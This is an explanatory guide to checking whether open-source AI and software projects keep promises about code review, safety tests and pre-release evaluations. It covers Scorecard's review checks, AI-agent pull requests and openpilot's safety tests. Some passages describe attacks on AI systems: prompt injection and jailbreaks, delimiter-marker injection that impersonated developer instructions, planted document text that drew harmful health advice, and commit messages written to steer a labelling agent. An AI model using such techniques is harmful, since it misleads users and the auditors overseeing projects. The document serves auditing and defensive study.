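AI models could make it practical to label every change. Härtel (2026) tested this in *Agentic Repository Mining* on 648 items that people had labelled in four earlier studies. He compared two ways of using a model. In one, the model received material he had chosen in advance, such as a commit message or a review thread. In the other, the model worked as an agent, searching a copy of the repository with ordinary command-line tools for up to 50 steps.

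The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the human labels. Both result columns are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with failed runs counted as wrong.

| Task | Items | Chosen material | Agent | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a changed line in a bug fix is for | 212 | 55.2% | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| Whether a review comment discusses a possible security defect | 135 | 57.0% | 59.3% | 36.3% |
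| Whether a commit corrects, adapts or improves the software | 129 | 91.5% | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| Whether a repository is a serious software project | 172 | 83.1% | 87.8% | 52.9% |

The agent did about as well as the model given chosen material, despite having to find its own evidence. It also never failed on an item because of length, while the other approach did so several times. The agent cost about 8.5 cents per item, compared with 2.6 cents for the other approach, so using it to label all 600 changes in the example would cost about $51. The result for repositories is less impressive than it looks, since the model scored 82.0% given only the repository's name and had probably seen many of the projects in training.

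The security task most resembles selecting safety-relevant changes, and its agreement of about 59% is too low to rely on. The human labels are partly at fault. Härtel examined 100 cases from all four tasks in which at least two approaches disagreed with the original label. He judged that 37 labels should change, that the instructions were ambiguous in 40 cases, and that the models were clearly wrong in only 17. He couldn't settle the other 6. But he knew about the disagreement when he judged these cases, which may have made him more willing to side with the models. The models are also several generations old, and he cautions that newer ones may give different results.

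The agents almost never answered "unclear", which is a more serious problem for a checker. The original human labelers had found 86 of the items unclear. All three agent versions had the option to say so, but they gave that answer for only zero, one and one of these items. A checker who reads only the cases that an agent marks as unclear would therefore review almost no cases.

People still need to write the labelling guide and try it on a sample, because an agent can't fix categories that overlap. They should read every change that would count as a violation, along with a random sample of those the agent rejected. They should also be more careful with a project that has a reason to mislead them, since its developers could write comments or commit messages to steer the agent, a risk that Härtel's test did not cover.

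## Checking whether changes were reviewed and signed off

After linking the 60 safety-relevant changes to their pull requests, the checker looks at whether a second person was involved in each one. Scorecard, the OpenSSF program that scores repositories, automates a rough version of this. Anyone checking by hand has to answer the same questions its developers did, such as whether a merge by a second person is enough.

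### How Scorecard counts reviews

Scorecard's Code-Review check works roughly as follows, according to OpenSSF's documentation from 2024:

1. The program takes about the last 30 commits and groups those that belong to the same review into one "changeset".
2. For each changeset, it looks for an approval on GitHub or an equivalent mark from another review tool, such as a "Reviewed-by" line from Gerrit.
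3. If it finds none, it accepts an "implicit review", which means that someone other than the committer merged the change.
4. It ignores reviews by bots, including AI reviewers, and gives no score if all the recent changes came from bots.
5. It converts the result into a score from 0 to 10.

OpenSSF doesn't count reviews by bots because they give no confidence that a second person understands the code, which matters if the author suddenly becomes unavailable.

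Grouping commits into changesets affects the result. Suppose two of four commits shared one review and the other two had none. Half the commits were reviewed, but the program counts three changesets and reports that one in three was reviewed.

Scorecard can also miss reviews that a project records in an unfamiliar format. In OpenSSF's *BUG*, a discussion from May 2024, a user reported that Scorecard missed reviews in the FreeBSD operating system. FreeBSD's developers write "Reviewed by:" without a hyphen and often add a link to the review. Scorecard took "https" from these links as the name of the review, so it grouped unrelated commits into a single changeset. With a proposed correction, it found 16 approved changesets out of 29. Anyone who gets a surprisingly low result should therefore read a few of the commits before believing it.

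Implicit review is the weakest evidence on the list, because the person who merged the change may not have reviewed it beyond seeing that the tests passed. When Scorecard's developers discussed the rule on OpenSSF's project page, one participant thought that a merge by someone other than the author was good enough. A developer of Envoy, a program that routes network traffic, replied that almost every Envoy change got an explicit approval, and suggested two separate checks. A checker should likewise count approvals separately from merges by a second person.

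The version 5 code listed on pkg.go.dev, an index of packages for the Go programming language, bases the whole check on one test called "codeApproved". Judging by its name, implicit reviews may no longer count, so it is worth testing the program on a change with a known history before relying on it.

An author may merge their own change after someone else has reviewed it. At Google, a reviewer marks a change "looks good to me" and the author then commits it, according to the website of Abseil, a Google software library. In projects that work this way, the name of the person who merged a change is almost no evidence of whether anyone reviewed it.

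### Why 28 reviews out of 30 can score zero

OpenSSF's documentation describes the scoring as levelled rather than proportional. A project loses 7 points for one unreviewed change by a human and the remaining 3 for a second. It loses 3 points in total for unreviewed changes by bots, however many there are. A project that reviewed 28 of its last 30 human changes would therefore get the same score as one that reviewed none.

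The program's output doesn't fit this description. FreeBSD had 13 changesets without approval, which should have produced a zero, but the program printed "score normalized to 5". A proportional rule would give 5, because 16 of the 29 changesets were approved and 16/29 of 10 is about 5.5, which is then rounded down. A Scorecard result from August 2025, published by Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source packages, has the same wording for a repository with 0 of 30 changesets approved. Both rules would give that repository a zero, so the FreeBSD result is better evidence.

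| Human changes reviewed, out of 30 | Score under the documented rule | Score under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 29 | 3 | 9 |
| 28 | 0 | 9 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who read only the documentation could take a score of 9 to mean nearly everything was fine, even though two of 30 changes had no review. If the project promised to review every change, those two changes broke that promise. The checker should ignore the score and use the count the program prints beside it.

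### Which branch settings outsiders can see

Projects can also make GitHub enforce review by protecting their main branch. If the rules require an approval and nobody can bypass them, the checker has good reason to think that every merged change was approved. Scorecard's Branch-Protection check looks for such rules, but according to OpenSSF, it needs administrator access to read five of the settings.

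| Setting | What can happen if it is off |
|---|---|
| Dismiss old approvals when someone adds a commit | An approval still counts after the author changes the code |
| Require approval of the latest push | Someone can add a final commit and merge it on the strength of an earlier approval |
| Apply the rules to administrators | An administrator can merge without the required approval |
| Require status checks | Someone can merge a change that failed its tests |
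| Require the branch to be up to date | Someone can merge a change that nobody tested with the latest code |

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers an alert for when someone turns off either of the settings that deal with code added after an approval. It warns that an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add a backdoor before merging.

Scorecard can give a project a higher score when an outsider runs it than when an administrator does. It awards points in tiers, and without administrator access, it treats the requirements it can't check as met. Suppose a project meets every requirement except two in the top tier: old approvals remain valid, and administrators can bypass the rules. The project would score 9 out of 10 if an administrator ran Scorecard, but 10 if an outsider did.

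GitHub also has a newer system of branch rules, called rulesets, and Scorecard can read all five settings there without special access. GitHub added a field that shows users whether they can bypass a ruleset. Outsiders will normally learn from it only that they can't, not whether the project's own staff can.

Even a fully visible setting shows only the current rule. A project may have turned on required approvals last week, after a year of merging without them. What the setting enforces has also changed. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that from then on an approval would count only towards the pull request where the reviewer gave it. GitHub also began to reject merges made on developers' own computers if the contents differed from GitHub's version of the merge. A rule that required approval is therefore weaker evidence for changes merged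 before June 2023. The update also cancelled some older approvals, so a dismissed approval from that time doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer changed their mind.

The history can often make up for settings the checker can't see. GitHub's API shows which commit each reviewer approved. If it differs from the last commit before the merge, the checker can read what the author added after the approval. If an administrator merged a change without approval, the rules didn't bind administrators at the time, whatever the settings are now.

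### Do projects follow their own contribution rules?

A checker will want to know how often projects break such rules, because a result that looks shocking in one project may be common across many. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compared the contribution guidelines of busy GitHub projects with what their developers did.

The researchers filtered a database of about 37 million projects down to 28,904 active ones that used continuous integration, and took the 100 with the most contributors. Of these, 72 had substantial guidelines, and GitHub's events feed provided data for 53. For four weeks they collected events such as commits, comments and pull requests. They joined related events into sequences and used a program called Disco to draw a process map for each project. The map shows the routes contributions took, such as from a pull request through a review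 to a merge, or straight to the main branch.

In 52 of the 53 projects, developers made commits to the main branch that the researchers couldn't link to a pull request. These "direct" commits averaged 93% of the total (median 99%, standard deviation 11%). Yet about 68% of the projects described pull requests as the way to contribute.

The estimate that 93% of commits skipped pull requests is probably much too high, so it doesn't show that written rules are nearly worthless as a guide to practice. The researchers linked commits to pull requests "where possible", using references that developers had written themselves, and counted a commit as having skipped pull requests if they found no link. They also found that developers rarely wrote such references, even in the 14 projects whose guidelines asked for them.

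Ordinary merging could produce much of the result. Suppose a project puts every change through a pull request with seven commits, and GitHub adds a merge commit whose message includes the pull request's number. If the researchers could link only the merge commit to the pull request, seven of every eight commits, or 88%, would look direct. Squashing has a smaller effect when the new commit's title contains the number, but a squashed commit with a rewritten title would also look direct. So would every commit in a project that reviews changes on a mailing list or in Gerrit. The researchers checked Disco's output by hand, but this might not reveal links missing from its input.

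The finding about 52 of 53 projects is also weaker than it seems, because a single failed link in four weeks was enough for a project to be counted. Some of these projects surely did allow direct commits, and guidelines are often written for newcomers while core developers follow other habits. The study therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much code goes unreviewed.

The paper uses "68%" for three different measures, which makes it easy to misquote. In the abstract, it is the share of projects that "diverge significantly" from the expected process. In the results, it is both the share that described contributing through pull requests and the share that reopened closed pull requests. The abstract's figure may count the projects that prescribed pull requests but had direct commits. If so, a single unlinked commit would be enough for a project to count as diverging significantly.

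People seem to follow rules about reporting vulnerabilities more often, though here the evidence is incomplete in a different way. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) examined 679 Python projects, each with at least one published vulnerability. About 300 had a security policy, and 285 of those asked people to report problems privately, for example by email. The study found 787 security issues, across 58 projects, that people had posted publicly after the policy appeared.

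The paper concludes that most developers follow the policies, but later describes non-compliance as frequent. Its data can't show which is right, because outsiders can't see how many reports were sent privately, as the rules require. If there were 10,000 private reports in addition to the 787 public ones that broke the rules, about 93% of all reports complied, but if there were 200, only about 20% did.

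Some of the 787 issues probably weren't violations. The researchers selected issues by labels containing words such as "security" or "risk", and the example they print is a request for a new feature. About 20 issues came from projects whose policies named no reporting channel or allowed public reports. People with no formal link to the project posted only 44% of the issues, although the researchers attribute most of the violations to outsiders. Members, collaborators and earlier contributors posted nearly all the rest, and some may have had good reasons, such as tracking work on a problem that was already public.

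Neither study gives a rate that a checker could use as a benchmark, because both counted apparent violations without reliably counting the cases where people complied.

### Signs that a review was nominal

Three signs can suggest that a reviewer did little more than click "approve": the approval came very quickly, the change was large, and the reviewer left no comments.

Approval speed is best considered together with the size of the change. It should be measured from the author's last push before the approval, because that is when the approved version first existed. A reviewer who approves 900 changed lines after 90 seconds would have had to read ten lines a second, which is too fast for anyone to read code. But they may have read a draft the day before or written part of the change with the author, or 850 of the lines may have come from a tool that updates lists of dependencies. A slow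 approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, since the pull request may have waited two days before the reviewer spent ten seconds on it.

A change with no comments may still have been reviewed. Good code from an experienced author may need none, and some teams discuss changes in chat or on calls. A long thread doesn't prove that anyone examined the code closely, since it could be entirely about spelling. The checker should also exclude bots' comments from the count, because an AI reviewer can leave many comments that no human has read.

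A pattern across many changes is better evidence than any single case. If one reviewer approved 30 changes in under a minute each, whether they had five lines or 2,000, private discussion is unlikely to explain all of them. The checker still can't show that the reviewer didn't read a particular change, and should describe these as approvals without visible signs of reading.

Real reviews are easier to confirm. If a reviewer comments on a specific line and the author corrects it, the reviewer must have read at least that part of the change. In the earlier example, a reviewer found a mistake in commit A and the author fixed it in commit B, so the record shows that the review improved the code. A project with many such exchanges in its safety-relevant folders has much stronger evidence of review than one with a perfect approval rate and no discussion.

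### Changes written by AI agents

AI coding agents can open pull requests, often from their own accounts. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rewrite a content filter, the agent opens a pull request, and the developer approves it. The record shows an author and a different approver, so a simple check that the two differ would pass the change, even though only one person was involved.

Whether the developer's approval breaks a promise of review by a second person depends on who counts as the author. Some projects specify this. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the policy of Selenium, a tool for testing websites. It says "You are the author" to contributors who use AI, and requires them to read and understand the output before they request a review. Under that rule, a developer who approved the rewritten filter would be reviewing their own work.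 If a policy doesn't cover the point, the checker should find out who directed the agent and list such changes separately.

There is some evidence that reviewers let flawed AI-written changes through. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by agents such as OpenAI Codex, Devin and Claude Code in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 675 related to security. Developers had merged 354 of these (52.4%) and closed 219 without merging, and 102 were still open.

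The researchers then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known types of weakness, on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the new version had at least one weakness that the old one lacked. The most common type was a text-matching pattern that certain inputs can make extremely slow, which an attacker could use to overload the software.

Many of the flawed changes were still merged. This suggests that a merge is poor evidence of careful review, even for security work, where one would expect reviewers to be alert. However, programs like Semgrep raise false alarms, and a reviewer may have seen a warning and correctly judged it harmless. The study also has no matching sample of human-written changes, so it doesn't show that reviewers are more lenient with AI-written ones. Its data end in August 2025, so the agents are at least a year old.

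### Rules on AI contributions and the traces they leave

Many projects have recently written rules for contributors who use AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found such rules in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, about 12%. The researchers added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand. Just over 83% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, usually with conditions.

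The conditions differ greatly in how easily an outsider could check them.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies | Trace that compliance would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A human must understand, review or test the work | 67.3% | Usually none, unless a reviewer asks questions and the contributor answers |
| Contributors must disclose their use of AI | 48.8% | A note in the pull request or commit message |
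| The human contributor is accountable | 43.4% | Usually none, though some projects require a sign-off |
| No AI in code contributions | 14.9% | None |

The most common condition is thus one of the hardest to check. Disclosure is easier to check when there is a note, which shows that the contributor disclosed something. A missing note could mean that they used no AI or that they hid it, so the share of pull requests with a note is not a compliance rate. In their earlier study of 118 policies, Hora and Robbes said it was unclear whether disclosures appear in issues, pull requests and commits at all, and the larger study doesn't measure this either.

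Anyone collecting records needs to know where the disclosure appears. Of the policies that specify a location, 65% specify the pull request description, which a git clone doesn't include, and 27% specify the commit message. The developers of Keras, a library for building AI models, want the disclosure in the pull request description. The developers of RustPython, a version of the Python language, want it in both places, with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message.

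Some project rules remove evidence about AI use. Under the policy of Requests, a popular Python library, contributors must delete any line that credits an AI tool as co-author, so a contributor who follows the rule leaves less evidence than one who doesn't. The kernel's developers recently stopped requiring commit messages to name the AI model, because they didn't want to give companies free advertising.

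These policies are also new and change quickly. Hora and colleagues traced the history of 92 files devoted to AI rules and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and already revised about half. A checker who applies today's wording to a change from last winter will often be using a rule that didn't exist when the change was made.

In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how much of this evidence survives in git. They searched the histories of projects affected by 35,774 published security advisories (notices about vulnerabilities) for signs of coding agents, then checked whether the commits cited in the advisories carried such signs. This produced 498 advisories, 29 of them false matches on people who share a name with an AI tool.

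Of the remaining 469, 448 had direct evidence, such as an agent's account or a credit in the commit message. The other 21 had only instruction or configuration files for an agent, which show that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not that the agent wrote the fix. Even the direct evidence is self-declared, so the researchers call these candidates for AI involvement. The true number is probably higher because many developers don't credit the agent.

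AI can also do the review in place of a human. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies ban AI-written comments, discussions or reviews. A reviewer who pasted an AI model's assessment into a comment would break such a rule, but the record would look like an ordinary human review.

### Checking sign-offs

To check a sign-off, the checker should first read what the policy in force at the time required the signer to certify. If it required only the Developer Certificate of Origin, the sign-off should not be counted as a safety check. If the signer also had to review the code, as with AI-assisted kernel changes, the sign-off at least records that someone accepted that duty.

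The next step is to compare the signer with the author and with whoever held the required role on that date. If the project promised approval from its current safety lead, a sign-off from last year's lead doesn't meet that commitment. The sign-off must also identify what it covers. A comment that names version 2.3 and its commit does this, but "Looks good, ship it" in a general discussion could refer to any of several versions.

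GitHub can enforce something close to a sign-off on changes. A project can list "code owners" for particular folders in a public file and require their approval for any change there. If the invented project named its safety lead as owner of the safety-relevant folders and turned on the approval requirement, each approval would come with evidence of who was responsible. But the lead could approve every change without ever agreeing that the result was ready to publish, so to check promise (c), that the safety lead signs off every release, the checker has to look for a statement about each of the four releases.

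### The constructed example: 60 safety-relevant changes

Promise (a) is that a second person reviews every safety-relevant change before it is merged. To test this, the checker sorts the 60 changes by the best evidence of review in the record. Nine changes have no approval and no comments from anyone other than the author.

| Evidence from before or at the merge | Changes | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
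|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approved the change | 51 | Counts | Counts |
| A second person merged it, with no approval | 5 | Does not count | Counts |
| Neither | 4 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Share that counts | 60 | 51/60 = 85% | 56/60 = 93% |

The checker should report both figures and the rule behind each. The difference comes entirely from five changes for which the only evidence is the name of the person who merged them.

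The promise covers every change, so 93% falls short. The four changes with no sign of a second person count against the project even on the lenient reading. Before calling them violations, the checker should rule out a failed link or a review recorded elsewhere. The checker should also look at what the changes did, because an unreviewed change that disables a content filter matters more to the model's users than one that corrects a spelling mistake, even though both break the promise.

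Automatic tools could easily have missed the problem. Hipcheck, a program from the American research organisation MITRE, calculates the share of a project's merged pull requests that have no approving review, and by default it allows up to 5%. It doesn't separate changes to safety-relevant folders from the rest. If reviewers had approved all of the other 540 changes, the share for the whole project would be 9 out of 600, or 1.5%, and the project would pass, even though the share among the safety-relevant changes is 9 out of 60, or 15%.

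Another problem is that Scorecard checks only about 30 recent commits. If each of the year's 600 changes was one commit and the nine without approval were scattered at random, the latest 30 would include none of those nine about 63% of the time. The project would then most likely get full marks for code review.

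## Checking whether safety tests exist, ran and could block a release

The invented project also promised that every release passes a safety evaluation first. A folder named "safety_tests" in its repository would be weak evidence of this, because a test can sit in a repository for years without anyone running it. Evidence for a test can reach four levels.

| Level | Trace to look for | What could still be wrong |
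|---|---|---|
| The test exists | A test file in the version of the code in question | Nobody ran it, or someone marked it to be skipped |
| It ran on the change | A CI run for the last commit before the merge, with the test's name in the log | The test failed, or the log is gone and only a green mark remains |
| The result survives | A log or report with the outcome of each test | The developers merged the change despite a failure |
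| A failure would have stopped the change | A rule, in force at the time, that required this test to pass | An administrator bypassed the rule |

The usual mistake is to assume from a test's existence that a failure would have blocked the release. Records that a test ran and evidence that it could block a release don't always occur together. A project may keep careful results from tests that never blocked anything, or enforce a strict blocking rule while its CI service deletes the logs.

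Blocking is the hardest level to establish because it concerns what would have happened if a test had failed. The best evidence is a change that failed a safety test and that the developers merged only after fixing it. If they merged a change while its safety test was failing, the test didn't block merges that day, whatever the rule said. If the test never failed, the checker can't tell from the history and has to rely on the settings. The file that defines the CI jobs is also worth reading, because developers can set a job to continue after an error and still show as passed.

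### What Scorecard's test check measures

Scorecard's CI-Tests check searches the status checks on about the last 30 commits for the names of known CI systems, according to OpenSSF. A name counts if it contains any of nine terms, including "jenkins", "github-actions", "e2e" and "test".

The check therefore doesn't distinguish safety tests from other automated jobs. A project would get credit for running nothing but a spelling corrector on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Under the rule as written, a job named "latest-docs" would also count, because "latest" contains "test". A real safety evaluation named "redteam-gate" would not count if it ran on the team's own system.

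Scorecard's Branch-Protection check gives points if the main branch requires at least one status check to pass before a merge, but a required spell check earns the same points as a required safety test. To find out whether a safety test could block a merge, an auditor has to read the names of the required checks and then open the files that define them.

Scorecard's Fuzzing check looks for evidence that a project tests its code with random or malformed input to expose bugs. For Go projects, it accepts fuzzing functions in the repository as evidence, so a project can get credit for tests it never runs.

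### Safety tests in 157 AI agent projects

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for safeguards and tests in 157 open-source AI agents, which are programs that let a language model act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and added projects from published lists. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026, used a language model, could be run and let the model act in some way. The searches returned 5,852 hits, including duplicates, so the 157 are a selection of popular projects, not a census.

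The researchers coded each project in four layers: the routes by which the agent can act, the safeguards on its actions, the tests, and the chains of events that could lead to harm. One such chain starts with a web page that influences a command the agent runs later. Every label had to point to something in the repository.

Safeguards were common but patchy. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 103 had a sandbox or similar barrier limiting what a command could affect. Of the 155 in which passwords or access keys could leak, 99 had measures to protect them. In 152 projects, the agent had several ways to get similar powers, so a safeguard on one might not cover another.

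The researchers sorted the tests into four overlapping groups.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks, or scenarios that imitate an attack | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the AI will read, such as a web page. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Only eight projects had visible tests for these, though both are among the best-known attacks on agents.

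The 49.7% counts projects with ordinary performance benchmarks too, so it isn't the share of projects that evaluate safety. Dai and colleagues describe tests of multi-step behaviour as rare, but give no separate count. In one example, the developers of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, test whether it picks the expected sequence of tools.

The study also reports that 97.8% of "affected" projects lacked adversarial tests. This appears to refer to 44 of the 45 projects in which the researchers saw a way for untrusted content to influence a later action, not to all 157 projects. The 45 is probably an undercount, because agents in 119 projects could use a browser, which exposes them to whatever is on the page.

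A project can also have good safety tests that don't cover the risk it made a promise about. The developers of browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a browser, test that the agent can't open forbidden websites and that the program removes password fields from what the model sees. The researchers still counted the project as having no test for prompt injection.

All these counts are at the lowest level of evidence. The researchers write that their labels record visible mechanisms or the intention to test, not whether anything works in use. If 95 of the 157 projects have public security tests, at most 60.5% run such tests on every change, and the share could be much lower. The counts are also somewhat uncertain because the researchers used a language model to help find the relevant files, though they checked the results by hand, and because they didn't measure how often two people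 coding the same project would agree.

### What auditors found in 25 AI projects

Earlier audits give some idea of how many tests exist but don't run. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, began auditing 25 popular AI projects, including Transformers and LangChain. Alpha-Omega funded the audits, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund supported them.

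Two of the 25 projects had fuzz tests in their code, but neither ran them in CI or through OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. Six projects had security-focused static analysis, which searches code for weaknesses without running it, but only one ran it on every commit. The numbers are small and nearly two years old, but they suggest a checker shouldn't assume that a test in the repository runs regularly.

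Running tests can uncover many bugs. Auditors added fuzzing to one project and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, which has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

They also spent four hours reading each project's code and found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI. One application sent the developer's instructions and the user's message to the model as a single text, separated by markers. It didn't remove these markers from what users typed, so an attacker could use them to end their own message early and add text that looked like the developer's instructions. All of the application's tests could have passed without revealing this flaw if none of them checked for it.

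Another application let users ask questions about documents they had uploaded. The auditors got the model to give harmful health advice by planting text in a document. They found this flaw by thinking about how people would use the application, and they couldn't trace it to a particular line of code. A program that checks repositories for test files and passing results can't find such a flaw.

A clean vulnerability history can mislead in a similar way, because it may just mean that nobody looked for vulnerabilities. Twelve of the projects had disclosed none in the previous two years, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on them.

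### From a safety requirement to a test in openpilot

openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is software that helps to steer a car and control its speed while the driver watches the road. Its developers publish their safety requirements and many of their tests, so an outsider can try to follow one requirement through the record.

In *Safety*, comma.ai's developers require that the driver can always take back control immediately by braking or pressing the cancel button. Their blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains how the code enforces this. A device called the panda connects openpilot to the car, and a variable in its software, "controls_allowed", determines whether openpilot may send control messages. Braking must switch the variable off at once.

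One of the public tests, in *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, covers part of this requirement for Hyundai cars. It switches "controls_allowed" off, tries to send the signals for the cruise control's "resume" and "set" buttons, and passes only if the safety code blocks both. Without this protection, openpilot might be able to turn the cruise control back on after the driver had taken over. To cover the rest of the requirement, the checker would need a second test that simulates the driver braking.

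That test's address is out of date. According to *Welcome to panda*, the safety code now comes from a related project, opendbc, which also documents the code's testing. Someone who checked only the panda repository might wrongly conclude that the developers had deleted their safety tests.

A copy of the *opendbc* project's introduction lists the tests that run in CI, including unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) of the safety logic for every supported car variant. The developers also require these tests to run every line of the safety code. This rule is demanding, but a test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault.

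A pull request shows how this works in practice. In October 2024 chrispypatt (2024), in *Toyota*, proposed letting openpilot control acceleration in some Toyota models. A copy of the discussion has these steps:

- In November 2024 someone shared a chat message saying that the "mutation tests" were failing. Such tests deliberately introduce errors into code to see whether the ordinary tests catch them.
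- In August 2025 a maintainer, jyoung8607, wrote that the safety code seemed basically fine but the tests needed work. The maintainer suggested a new one, to check that openpilot couldn't send acceleration commands through the wrong type of message.
- In September chrispypatt rewrote the tests. The maintainer then accepted the change, subject to a review by comma because it affected safety code.
- Another developer replied that the safety changes could go ahead because the feature was behind a debug setting. The maintainer merged the pull request on 29 September, with the note "10 checks passed".

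The record shows that safety tests exist. They very probably ran on this change, since CI runs the script that runs all the tests. But the note doesn't name the ten checks, so the checker would have to open the logs to confirm this, and the logs may be gone after a year. The maintainer delayed the merge until the tests were better, which is good evidence that people treated them as a condition for merging, but doesn't show that GitHub would have rejected the merge if a test had failed.

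Anyone can also download the merged version and rerun the tests. This would show whether the code passes, which matters more to a driver, but not whether the developers ran the tests at the time.

The openpilot developers say in *Safety* that they test the software in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles before each release. Simulated tests can run in public CI, but outsiders can't see records of tests on hardware or on the road unless the company behind openpilot publishes them. The developers also require any fork that changes the safety code to keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them. This is easier to check, because an outsider can compare the fork's tests with openpilot's and then run the fork's.

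### Why model evaluations leave weaker traces

openpilot is an unusually favourable case. Its developers say that the panda's protections don't depend on the neural network, so ordinary unit tests can check them. When a project promises that a language model will refuse dangerous requests, the behaviour comes from the model itself, and the team has to evaluate the model.

Evaluations leave fewer traces partly because they are slow and expensive to run. A unit test may take less than a second, so a project can run thousands of them on every change. An evaluation may take hours on expensive chips, and people may have to grade some of the answers. Teams therefore tend to run evaluations only before a release, or reuse the result from an earlier version.

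Evaluations also often run on a separate computing cluster, so GitHub has no record of them unless someone posts a result by hand. The detailed results may be in a private experiment tracker or a spreadsheet, while the public sees only a number in the model card.

Randomness makes even a saved result harder to interpret. A unit test normally gives the same answer each time, but a language model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. Suppose the pass mark is 95% refusals on 200 dangerous requests, and the model refuses each request with a probability of 94%. The model isn't good enough, but it will reach the pass mark by luck in about 34% of runs. If p is the chance of passing one run, the chance of at least one pass in k independent runs is

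1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 34% chance of passing each independent run of an evaluation, its chance of passing at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%. A team that runs the evaluation three times and publishes the best result will therefore usually report a pass. The checker should ask for a list of all runs, including failures, and find out whether the team chose the pass mark before seeing any results.

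### Putting the evaluation, the result and the release in order

An evaluation can inform the decision to release a model only if it finishes before the release. It also has to start after the team has finished the model, or it will have tested something else. Write v for the time when the team finalised the version, s and e for the start and end of the evaluation, and r for the time of release. The promise requires

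v ≤ s < e < r.

For each of these times, the checker should note who recorded it. GitHub's own record of when a CI run started is fairly reliable. A date inside a results file is only as reliable as the person who wrote the file. Suppose a file dates the evaluation to 3 March, the release came out on 5 March, and the file first appeared on GitHub on 9 March. The team may well have run the evaluation in time, but the public record shows only that the result existed by 9 March. The checker should report both the 3 March and 9 March dates.

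For the release date, the checker should use the "published" date in GitHub's API, because the "created" date is that of the underlying commit. If the team had already put the model on Hugging Face or given customers access, the checker should use that earlier date instead. All times should be in the same time zone. A run that ends at 23:30 on 3 March in California ends on 4 March in London, so mixing time zones could reverse the apparent order of the run and a release that night.

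### The constructed example: four releases

The invented project's team told the checker that it runs its evaluations on a private cluster and posts every log in a public GitHub folder. The team published its pass mark of 95% refusals in January, before the first of the year's four releases.

| Release | Published | Evaluation ran | Refusals | Evaluated before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 10 February | 5 February | 97% | Yes |
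| 2.2 | 12 May | 7 May | 96% | Yes |
| 2.3 | 20 August | 25 August | 96% | No |
| 2.4 | 18 November | No record | No record | Unknown |

For releases 2.1 and 2.2, the logs reached GitHub before publication, so the checker doesn't have to trust the team for the dates. If the logs belong to the versions that users downloaded, they support the promise's two claims, that the evaluation ran in time and that the model passed. But the folder contains only one run for each release, and the checker can't tell whether the team left out earlier failed runs.

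Release 2.3 passed its evaluation five days too late. Before counting this against the project, the checker should confirm that 25 August is the date the evaluation ran, not the date the log was uploaded, and check for an earlier run. If there wasn't one, the team broke its promise, even though the model later passed.

The team therefore evaluated two of its four releases in time, or three if the evaluation of 2.4 was also on time. The promise covers every release, so the late evaluation of 2.3 alone breaks it.

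None of the recorded evaluations failed, so the record doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped a release. But the team published version 2.3 without an evaluation result, so if a rule required one, either nothing enforced it or someone bypassed it.

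## What the histories of open-weight model releases show

The hypothetical project posts its evaluation logs publicly, so a checker can compare their dates with the release dates. When a developer publishes only a model's weights, the main public record is usually the model's Hugging Face repository. It is a good record of what the developer published and when, but it covers very little of the work before publication.

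### What a model repository records

Hugging Face stores each model in a git repository. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose commits include edits to its model card, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The site also keeps discussions, where users ask questions, report problems and propose changes through pull requests. Developers can mark versions with branches and tags.

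Developers usually train a model, evaluate it and decide whether to release it before the first commit, and these are the steps that matter most to a safety promise. Marin 32B's developers worked in public, and their retrospective describes several fixes that failed, a change of architecture halfway through training, and a final stage that they abandoned and repeated after finding test questions in the training data. If they had uploaded only the finished weights, outsiders would have seen none of this.

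A repository can still help to date a claim. If the model card contained the safety results on release day, the developer must have had them by then, so the checker should read the release-day version of the card as well as the current one.

### What researchers learned from the commits

The large studies of Hugging Face histories are from 2023 and 2024, and the site has grown so much since then that their percentages are best read as descriptions of the site at that time. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) uses data on more than 380,000 models, collected in November 2023. Seven months later the site had about 700,000.

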